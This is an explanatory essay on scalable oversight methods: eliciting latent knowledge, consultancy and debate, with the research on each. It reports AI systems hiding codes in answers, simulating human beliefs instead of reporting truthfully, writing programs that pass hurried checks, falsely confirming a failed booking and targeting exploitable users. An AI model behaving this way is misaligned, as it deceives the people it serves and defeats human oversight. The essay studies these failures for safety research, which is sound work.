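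Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe two ways the bottleneck could fail. The reporter could put a code in its answers, or the predictor could ask something like "What was the input?" and do all the substantive computation itself. To prevent both, they suggest penalising answers that are long or have high entropy, as well as questions and answers that don't look like human ones. They acknowledge that these restrictions could make the system worse at prediction, but think the loss in accuracy might be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, contains enough information.

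A commenter doubted that hidden codes had such a simple solution and asked how the penalties would work. The reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage arbitrary variation in the answers, assuming that coded answers have higher entropy than true ones, but wouldn't deal with codes in the choice of a plausible world.

In the example with 30 questions, a strong enough penalty could remove the code's advantage by limiting the answers to about 14 bits. But the penalty doesn't control what the answers mean. A reporter could answer "no" to 90% of the questions and use a private rule to choose which ones get a "yes", and its answers would have the same entropy as an honest reporter's. The penalty could also discourage honesty on unusual nights, when the true answers are hard to predict and people most need to hear them.

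### Using a model of human reasoning

Another strategy from the contest comes closer to using a human as a relay. The predictor works on a problem for a while, and the reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms. A second AI, which reasons as a human would but perhaps better, continues the work. The reporter translates the result back for the predictor, which uses it to finish its prediction.

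The hope was that the predictor would have to describe the situation honestly to get useful work out of its helper. If it told the helper only what a human would already believe, it would first have to do the human's reasoning itself, so the helper would save it no effort.

But the Alignment Research Center found that a false description can still get useful work out of the helper. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some computation $C$. The reporter could describe an invented world in which a computer in the corner of the room is running $C$, and everything that happens next depends on its output. The helper then has to compute $C$ to work out what happens next. The predictor gets its result, but the helper's beliefs have almost nothing to do with the real room.

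A real person in this position could reason carefully and still be wrong about everything that matters. This resembles the memory-palace code, but uses the person's reasoning instead of their memory. It might also be harder to notice, because a description of a room sounds more like ordinary information than a list of coloured objects does.

*ELK Proposal* describes a more careful version of this strategy. During training, the AI hands its work to a fixed model of a human at a random moment and for a random share of the available time. The AI also describes the situation to this human model when it has to answer questions, so the random timing should make it hard to use one description for thinking and another for reporting. Simulating what a person would believe would also take up time that the AI could have used for prediction.

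Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, found a counterexample to this version too. The AI could show the human model what some imaginary extra cameras would record. In the training scenarios, these videos would show the room accurately and might help with prediction about as much as an honest translation. In other situations, the tampering would make these videos misleading too, and the human model would conclude that the diamond was safe.

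Another objection was that honest translation probably takes more computation as the AI becomes more sophisticated, while simulating a human takes the same amount. The AI might do better by giving the human model just enough to produce the expected answers and storing its own calculations in the rest of the model.

A commenter suggested an even simpler approach, showing the human model several video clips and asking which looks most realistic. The AI could learn from the reaction without revealing anything it knew about the diamond. The proposal's author accepted that the design could fail in these ways, and estimated a 90% chance that every simple design has counterexamples.

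### Usefulness to an actual human

Developers could instead reward the reporter when its answers help a real person, for example by improving that person's predictions of future video. The Alignment Research Center argued that a human simulator would do better than an honest reporter under this rule, even though the rule seems closer to rewarding understanding.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. An honest reporter tells the person about the theft and the screen. The person then has to guess how long the screen will keep showing the diamond and whether anything will reveal the trick, and may wrongly expect the camera to show an empty pedestal. A human simulator says that the diamond is on the pedestal, and the person correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing it there.

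The human simulator can do this because it already has the predictor's forecast of the whole video. It works out what a person would believe after watching all of it and answers accordingly. The person's ordinary assumptions then lead to good predictions, even when their beliefs about the room are false.

A simulator that has to match future video needs more computation, which might give honest reporters some advantage. The Alignment Research Center didn't think this solved the problem, because the predictor might predict that tampering will succeed before it has computed what really happened. Asking people about the diamond instead of the video would avoid rewarding the false report if the developers could grade the answers without relying on the same camera.

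## Consultancy: one AI adviser and a human who decides

Consultancy uses only one AI, an adviser. The judge can usually question it before either accepting or rejecting its answer or stating how likely the answer is to be right. The adviser is rewarded if the judge accepts its answer, or its reward equals the probability the judge states. Suppose a hospital manager wants to know whether a new scheduling system will shorten waiting times. The adviser argues that it will, and the manager asks about costs and about other hospitals. If the manager ends up 80% sure, the adviser's reward is 0.8, even if the system would make waiting times longer.

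### Who chooses the answer

In most consultancy experiments, researchers assign the adviser an answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. Judges who are right more than 50% of the time can therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones.

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Fabien Roger (2024) proposed this in *Open consultancy* as a way to train an AI that people don't trust. The AI picks a side and justifies it, a judge who knows less states how likely that side is to be right, and this probability becomes the AI's reward. After training, people take the side the AI picks as the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and some later work use the name more loosely, for an adviser that picks its own side, whether or not it was trained to be convincing.

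An open consultant is an AI that chooses which answer to argue for. Roger reasons that if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, training will push even a dishonest AI towards the truth. Suppose the best argument for the true answer makes the judge 70% sure of it, and the best argument for the false answer makes the judge 60% sure of that. A fully trained open consultant will always argue for the true answer. If answers were assigned at random instead, a judge who accepts anything above 50% would accept whichever answer the AI was given and be right half the time. But if the best argument for the false answer makes the judge 75% sure, the open consultant will always argue for the false answer, while the judge in the assigned version is still right half the time.

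The adviser's uncertainty about the judge can also favour honesty. In one of Roger's examples, the adviser must support its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, and the judge can read only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, while quotations in other languages leave the judge's confidence at 50%. An adviser that doesn't know which languages the judge reads does best by always arguing for the truth, in case the judge understands.

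Akbir Khan, who had run experiments on debate, objected that true arguments may have no advantage in consultancy. He could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work worse than debate for very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. In a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he pointed out that its results didn't show whether an adviser that training has made as convincing as possible still does best by arguing for what it believes.

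Developers would also have to train the judge carefully, because a judge who learned from an open consultant that was nearly always right might come to accept every argument. The consultant would then get full reward whatever it argued. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if someone had picked the side at random.

### How closely it resembles RLHF

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF in debate experiments. In both, one model gives an answer and reasons for it, someone approves or disapproves, and nobody argues for the other side.

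Open consultancy is a closer match to RLHF, because a model in RLHF normally chooses its own answer. But Roger notes that the reward model in RLHF usually responds to more than how convincing an answer is. It may have seen the correct answers to similar questions in training, so it can sometimes check whether an answer is correct instead of judging the argument for it. This is not possible for the questions that motivate scalable oversight, because nobody knows their answers.

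Unlike judges in consultancy, people who rate responses for RLHF often see a finished response and don't cross-examine the model. Another difference is that many consultancy experiments instruct a model to be persuasive without training it on the judge's reactions, so they show how a persuasive message affects a judge, but not what an adviser would learn from thousands of verdicts.

### Contrary evidence and persuasive skill

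Suppose the hospital adviser knows of a trial in which the scheduling system made waiting times longer. If it mentions the trial, the manager's confidence falls from 80% to 60% and the adviser loses 0.2 of its reward. If it leaves the trial out, it loses nothing unless the manager finds out before giving a verdict. The manager could ask about unfavourable trials, but the same adviser would answer the question. It might admit an objection that it can easily answer, which would make it look candid.

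The adviser benefits from disclosing contrary evidence if the judge knows enough to notice an omission and penalise it. In open consultancy, strong contrary evidence could also make the adviser switch sides and argue that the system won't work. The adviser would then have the same incentive to leave out the evidence in the system's favour.

An adviser that gets better at persuasion can make the judge less accurate. If the adviser argues for each answer half the time, and the judge accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong answers at rate $b$, the judge's accuracy is

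$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Suppose an adviser argues for right and wrong answers equally often. With a clumsy adviser, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and is correct 70% of the time. With a skilful adviser, the judge accepts 98% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 56.5%. Right answers were already easy to defend, so the extra skill mostly gets more wrong ones accepted.

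*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Khan's experiments, where stronger advisers won more agreement and made judges less accurate. Michael's talk adds the caveat that the AI judge was far too trusting, believing the adviser about 90% of the time. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that an adviser would choose to lie. The skilful adviser in the example still succeeds more often with right answers than with wrong ones, so it would argue for the right ones if it could choose.

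### Trusting an adviser that is usually right

People can accept a wrong answer because the adviser deceives them by telling them something that its own information shows to be false. But training can also favour errors that people fail to notice, even if the model has no information showing that they are errors. People may also trust a usually reliable adviser too much, even without any reward for persuasion. A lie detector might catch deception, but it wouldn't catch honest mistakes or stop people from deferring to an adviser because of its good record.

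Recchia and colleagues studied overtrust, starting with data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who questioned a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they didn't consult the model at all. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which would stop working once the model knew everything they did. But people probably also asked more about harder questions, so the longer conversations may not have caused the errors. The pattern didn't appear on the reading-comprehension task.

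The researchers then ran an experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which had got exactly three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

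Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but anyone who had copied the model's original answers would have scored 75%. The people who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, although in an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer this time. In about 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

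Their main experiment gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants stated their confidence, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to research when checking its answer.

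| Group | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | About half of 106 | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then online research | About half of 106 | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | – | 75% |

The research questions didn't help, and in the first wave of participants they were associated with slightly lower accuracy. Their quality may be one reason. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The group without AI help was too small for a firm comparison, but two of its ten members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

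People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who knows only that an adviser is right 75% of the time can reasonably be 75% confident in each answer, but good research should then lower their confidence in the wrong ones. In the conference version, also called *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues quote participants who took the lack of contradicting evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One leaned towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

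GPT-4 was not rewarded for convincing these people and probably wasn't trying to mislead them, so the experiment shows that an adviser can be hard to check even when it isn't deceiving anyone. The experiment covers only simple aids and difficult subjects, but the same problem could affect other designs if judges can guess which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is safe may expect it to be right from the start because it has been right about so much else.

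### Errors that survive checking

Training on approval can make an adviser harder to check even if it never learns to lie. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, best known for its disputed reading comprehension results, also included a programming experiment. The researchers first observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They then trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which had about 34 tests on average. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other.

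Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. Training the model raised their approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so students had to rely more on their tests.

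This looks more like selection than deception, because training reinforced any program that passed the simple tests, whether or not the model recognised it as wrong. A detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on this one. That fits this explanation, though the detector may have failed for other reasons. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

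The critics of the reading-comprehension experiment didn't re-run this one. It remains good evidence of what happens when the reward involves as little checking as a hurried human would do, but the researchers based the reward on a rule they wrote rather than on the students' own approval.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science* later that year) tested persuasion on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after. These ratings had no correct answer, but the researchers could check the facts the models cited. A model and human fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

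Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use moral appeals or storytelling. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as they could. But the most persuasive models also became less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. About 40% of the effect of talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o remained a month later.

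The researchers also used a form of best-of-N, in which a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. With open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model was trained to predict changes in opinion rather than to prefer false claims, but choosing the most persuasive replies still led to more false claims.

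To test whether false claims made the models persuasive, the researchers told one model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness didn't increase significantly. Across the experiments, false claims also didn't make conversations more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore think the errors are more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

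The test with made-up information was fairly weak, because the model made only slightly more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. In Wei and colleagues' mock trials, fabrication was associated with larger shifts in belief, but the juror was an AI and the models had only a fixed list of real evidence. An adviser with plenty of true facts to choose from may have less need to make things up.

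### Saying something the model has evidence against

The clearest example of something like deception comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

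The false confirmation, unlike a flawed program, contradicted an error message the chatbot had just received. Williams and colleagues were still careful about attributing intent. The chatbots' written reasoning sometimes included plans to manipulate users, usually for the users' supposed benefit, but this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its response.

In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their personalities and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

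Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but became more likely to steer people away from making them. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot therapist's scores on safety tests but didn't change its harmful behaviour much.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed their feedback to be exploitable. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and target exploitable people if they exist, but they don't measure how common such people are. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support for their results, so later doubts about that study's reading-comprehension experiment weaken the support somewhat.

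They also point out that paid raters should be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A judge in consultancy is somewhere in between. The judge checks the adviser mainly by asking questions, but those questions also show the adviser what the judge knows, doubts and cares about.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Studies of debate often use consultancy with assigned answers as the baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this baseline too weak. If debate does better, this may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

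Judge accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight when the adviser chooses its own answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge always accepts the adviser's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so a judge who always accepted its answers would be just as accurate on that sample without providing any oversight.

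One of the debate researchers defended the assigned version in a reply to Roger's post. The researcher said that nobody meant it for practical use, but that starting from 50-50 makes it easier to see how much information each method gives the judge. That is a good reason to use the assigned version for measuring information, but it doesn't help developers find out which method would train an honest adviser.

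For that purpose, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what an AI earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F.$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. These come from two separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. A positive ASD means the AI earns more by being honest.

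If the judge ends up 80% sure of the true answer in one conversation and 60% sure of the false answer in the other, then

$$\text{ASD} = \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29.$$

The table compares this with the accuracy of a judge who hears one of the two arguments at random and accepts an answer if it seems more than 50% likely.

| $p_T$ | $p_F$ | ASD | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 50% |
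| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 100% |

In three of the four cases the judge accepts everything, so accuracy is the same. But the adviser has a clear reason to be honest in the first case, almost none in the second, and a reason to lie in the third.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers. They used a version of the score that avoids infinite values and equals $2(p_T - p_F)$, where $p_T$ is the judge's final belief in the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and $p_F$ is its final belief in the false answer after an adviser argues for that. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, a gap of only 14 to 18 percentage points between the two beliefs. When the judge read a single argument and couldn't ask questions, which the researchers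 treat as a simple model of RLHF, the score was 1.23, a gap of about 61 points. When the judge heard no argument at all, the gap was about 62 points, so talking to a consultant removed most of the advantage that the true answer already had.

The researchers conclude that questioning the adviser made this judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. The consultants were told that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while the single-argument advisers were told to find a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan's experiments found little difference between consultancy with and without questions. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that consultancy is a good stand-in for RLHF, but it doesn't show that questions generally make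 judges worse.

To calculate the ASD, researchers need the right answers and a model that can argue dishonestly about as well as a truly dishonest one would. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too. A positive ASD is better evidence that training would favour honesty than that the person asking for advice is protected. With an ASD of 0.29, training would favour honesty, but someone who heard the false argument in the meantime would still come away 60% sure that it was true.

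## Debate: two AIs argue and a human picks the winner

A consultant can leave out an unfavourable trial because nobody else in the conversation knows about it. Debate adds a second AI that knows as much as the first and gains by mentioning the trial. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2018.

### The rules and the hope

Both AIs see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner. The human might be told, for example, to choose the debater that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

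Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Many experiments instead make one side argue for a falsehood. OpenAI did this in its first test, which used images of handwritten digits, so that a win for the honest side would show that honesty was the better strategy.

The debaters learn through self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and training reinforces the moves that win. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. An untrained debater only has to beat another untrained debater, so the difficulty rises as both improve. Because human time is expensive, a second model that predicts the human's verdict would judge most of the training debates. After training, developers need only the debaters' opening answers, not the rest of the debate.

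The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent has to find only one inconsistency. OpenAI's researchers tried this informally with human debaters, who argued about whether a photo the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog, and who could each reveal one pixel. If the honest debater points out the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass, the liar then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. Lying was extremely difficult against people who knew how to play, though OpenAI accepted that someone could believe this about cats and dogs and still doubt it for moral questions.

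If the claim holds, OpenAI hopes that both debaters will be honest at equilibrium, the point where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### One path down a tree

OpenAI's main example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a human who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice objects that the human's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

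Each debater could have made many other statements, each with its own replies. Together these form a tree far too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows one path down it. This path is informative because both debaters want to win. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, Alice would have used it, so Bob's success on this point is evidence that the other objections would have failed too. Similarly, a beginner can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

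Following a single path keeps debates short, but it makes some rules unnatural. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was still a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, even if there are several. OpenAI worried that judges would find this second rule hard to apply, and might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after learning that a weaker one was misleading.

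### What a simple judge could decide

To find out how hard the questions could be, OpenAI replaced the human with a simple computer program. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

| Set-up | What the judge does | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
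| No debaters | Works out the answer alone | P |
| One AI supplies a solution | Checks the solution | NP |
| Alice makes a statement and Bob replies | Checks whether the reply defeats the statement | $\Sigma_2\text{P}$ |
| The number of turns grows with the question's length | Checks the end of the debate | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one example. In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question $q$ if

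$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1.$$

This means Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever reply $x_2$ Bob makes, she has a further statement $x_3$, and so on until the judge $H$ rules for her. OpenAI proved that for any problem in PSPACE, designers can choose a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a claim that would take too long to check directly. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 170. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, perhaps 95 up to 500 and 75 above it. The second count is wrong, because the true figure is 73, so Bob challenges it. Alice then has to split that range in the same way. After about ten splits, Alice is left with a false claim about a single number, such as that 851 is prime.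 The judge finds that 851 is 23 times 37, and Bob wins. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, the same method takes about 100 splits, while checking every number would take more than $10^{30}$ checks.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read, and finds that very few can be enough. If the answer depends on all $n$ input bits, the judge must read at least on the order of $\log n$ bits.

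OpenAI presents the theorem only as an analogy. The theorem shows that the right answer wins if both sides play perfectly before a judge who follows the rules, but not that people can judge this way or that training would produce debaters who play this well.

### What the argument assumes

In the prime-counting debate, the judge accepts Alice's count for the first half of the range without checking it, because Bob would have challenged it if it were wrong. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that the judge therefore has to assume that at least one debater is honest. According to a comment in the same discussion, the right answer must also have a supporting tree of arguments in which a human can verify every step, and the debaters must be able to find that tree.

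Human judges also tend to rate an argument as stronger when they already agree with its conclusion, and a single debate may not be enough to change their minds. OpenAI suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, training the judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding those. A majority vote helps with individual mistakes but not with a bias that most judges share. It is easy to measure whether each new statement still reverses the human's opinion near the end of a debate. If it does, the outcome depends on where the debate happens to stop.

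The judge should also be willing to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the question is too hard to settle. Otherwise a debater could avoid every difficult question by claiming ignorance.

The debaters need roughly equal skill, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Self-play mostly solves this by using the same model for both sides. Speaking first or second may still be an advantage, but designers can measure this and run each debate in both orders. Equal skill doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

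Training also has to lead to honest play, which might not last. OpenAI describes a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a range of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) shows that debaters may fail to learn a winning honest strategy even when one exists. In one example, Alice sometimes starts with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and Bob keeps giving a reply that lets it succeed. Alice wins every round, so she never tries anything else. On average, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, however long training lasts. Bob's play counts as optimal because the usual standard is based only on the worst case, in which Bob would lose every round anyway. If Bob is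 instead held responsible only for rounds that Bob could have won, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$, where $d$ is the most mistakes that the best learner would make with a perfect judge. This happens even if the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a learner's error rate can eventually approach the share of labels that are wrong. The debates are constructed examples, so we can't tell from them how often real training would run into the problem.

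The zero-sum reward has been controversial. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes giving a debater one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument and taking two points from the debater it defeats. The aim was to make conceding more attractive than lying in the hope of getting the last word. But the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík had warned that other reward schemes could make debaters keep quiet about each other's flaws. For example, pointing out a flaw might raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If both debaters do worse when the judge is confused, the debater may do better by not mentioning the flaw. The proposal's author later accepted that the argument for the new scoring was weak, because a judge's inability to tell honest arguments from endless dishonest ones is a bigger problem than the scoring rule.

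### Persuasion still earns the reward

In debate, as in consultancy, the judge's verdict decides the reward. An opponent makes it harder to win with a falsehood, but only if the opponent can expose it and the judge recognises that it has been exposed.

Suppose a judge accepts Alice's answer unless an objection from Bob succeeds. If the answer is false, Bob finds and explains the flaw with probability $e$, and the judge recognises a sound explanation with probability $r$. If the answer is true, Bob tries a misleading objection, which the judge accepts with probability $f$. Then

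$$\text{false answer wins} = 1 - er, \qquad \text{true answer wins} = 1 - f.$$

Alice does better with the truth only if $er > f$. In the table, the judge always accepts 30% of misleading objections.

| | $e$ | $r$ | False answer wins | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable opponent, good judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% | 70% |
| Capable opponent, poor judge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% | 70% |
| Weak opponent, good judge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 76% | 70% |

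If any step in exposing a lie fails, the debater who told it can win. Training then reinforces the lies that the judge accepts, as it did with a single adviser.

The binary verdict penalizes a narrow loss as much as a heavy one, so a losing debater has reason to take risks, such as looking for an unusual but important argument or misleading the judge. OpenAI suggests that a graded score could discourage risks that make the average result worse.

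*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that judges who care about consequences will approve of many things besides a good answer to a narrow question. If a debater offered valuable information about another subject, the judge might prefer it to a correct but unimportant answer. Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still influence the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* illustrates this with a debater who could prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

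### A model of when truth wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a mathematical model to study when the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate. In the model, both debaters know the true state of the world. Kovařík and Carey say a debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an answer with no error.

They mostly study a simple version called feature debate, in which each statement reveals one feature of the world. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but has the patience for only $N$ statements from each side. If the debaters answer $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the judge ends up with the estimate $\hat f$, the first debater's reward is

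$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|.$$

The second debater gets $-u_1$, so each debater is rewarded for giving an answer closer than its opponent's to what the judge ends up believing. The truth affects these rewards only through its effect on $\hat f$. Kovařík and Carey don't model lies about individual features, because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate promotes truth, because either side can reveal all of them alone. With just one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

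- Some questions are unfair to one side. To prove that all 20 valves in a factory are closed, an honest debater has to show all 20, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. After seeing ten closed valves, a judge who thinks each of the others is equally likely to be open or closed gives the claim a chance of 1 in 1,024.
- Other questions produce unstable debates. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are "yes", one missing feature can leave the judge at 50%. If the judge expects "yes" to be rare, the estimate can instead swing from one side to the other with each surprise, and the judge is confident every time.
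- A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest side then has to use up a statement, or several, explaining it away. The passport objection works like this if Bob has no statements left in which to mention the expedited service.

Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

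They also found more favourable cases. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each side presents its strongest evidence first, and the judge's remaining error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. The judge can also get close to the truth early if the features become less important in a known way. For example, suppose each feature matters half as much as the one before and each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. After 16 statements from each side, the error is at most one-sixteenth of a fixed limit on how much the answer can vary.

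### When both sides can find support

Suppose eight hospitals have tried the scheduling system from the consultancy example. One debater argues that waiting times fell in a high share of them, and the other argues for a low share. Each must truthfully report the result at two of the eight hospitals. The manager initially thinks each hospital is equally likely to have improved or not.

If at least two hospitals improved and at least two didn't, one debater reports two successes and the other reports two failures. The manager counts the two successes and expects half of the other four hospitals to have improved:

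$$\frac{2 + 4 \times 0.5}{8} = 0.5.$$

This is what the manager believed before the debate. It happens in 238 of the 256 possible patterns of results.

| Hospitals that improved | Possible patterns | True share | Manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 to 6 | 238 | 25% to 75% | 50% |
| 7 | 8 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 75% |

The manager's average error is 13.7 percentage points without a debate and 12.7 with one. Seeing results from four hospitals picked at random would reduce it to 9.4 points, so the debaters' choice of evidence is less informative here than a random sample. A manager who understood how debaters choose their evidence could work out the right answer in the 18 extreme patterns. For example, if the optimistic debater can report only one success, there must be only one. Understanding the debaters' choices wouldn't help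 in the other 238 patterns.

The debaters' own answers don't help either. Even if six hospitals improved, a debater can't do better than answering 50%, because that is what the manager will believe. The speaking order makes no difference, so this debate would pass Kovařík and Carey's check even though it can leave the manager wrong by up to 25 percentage points.

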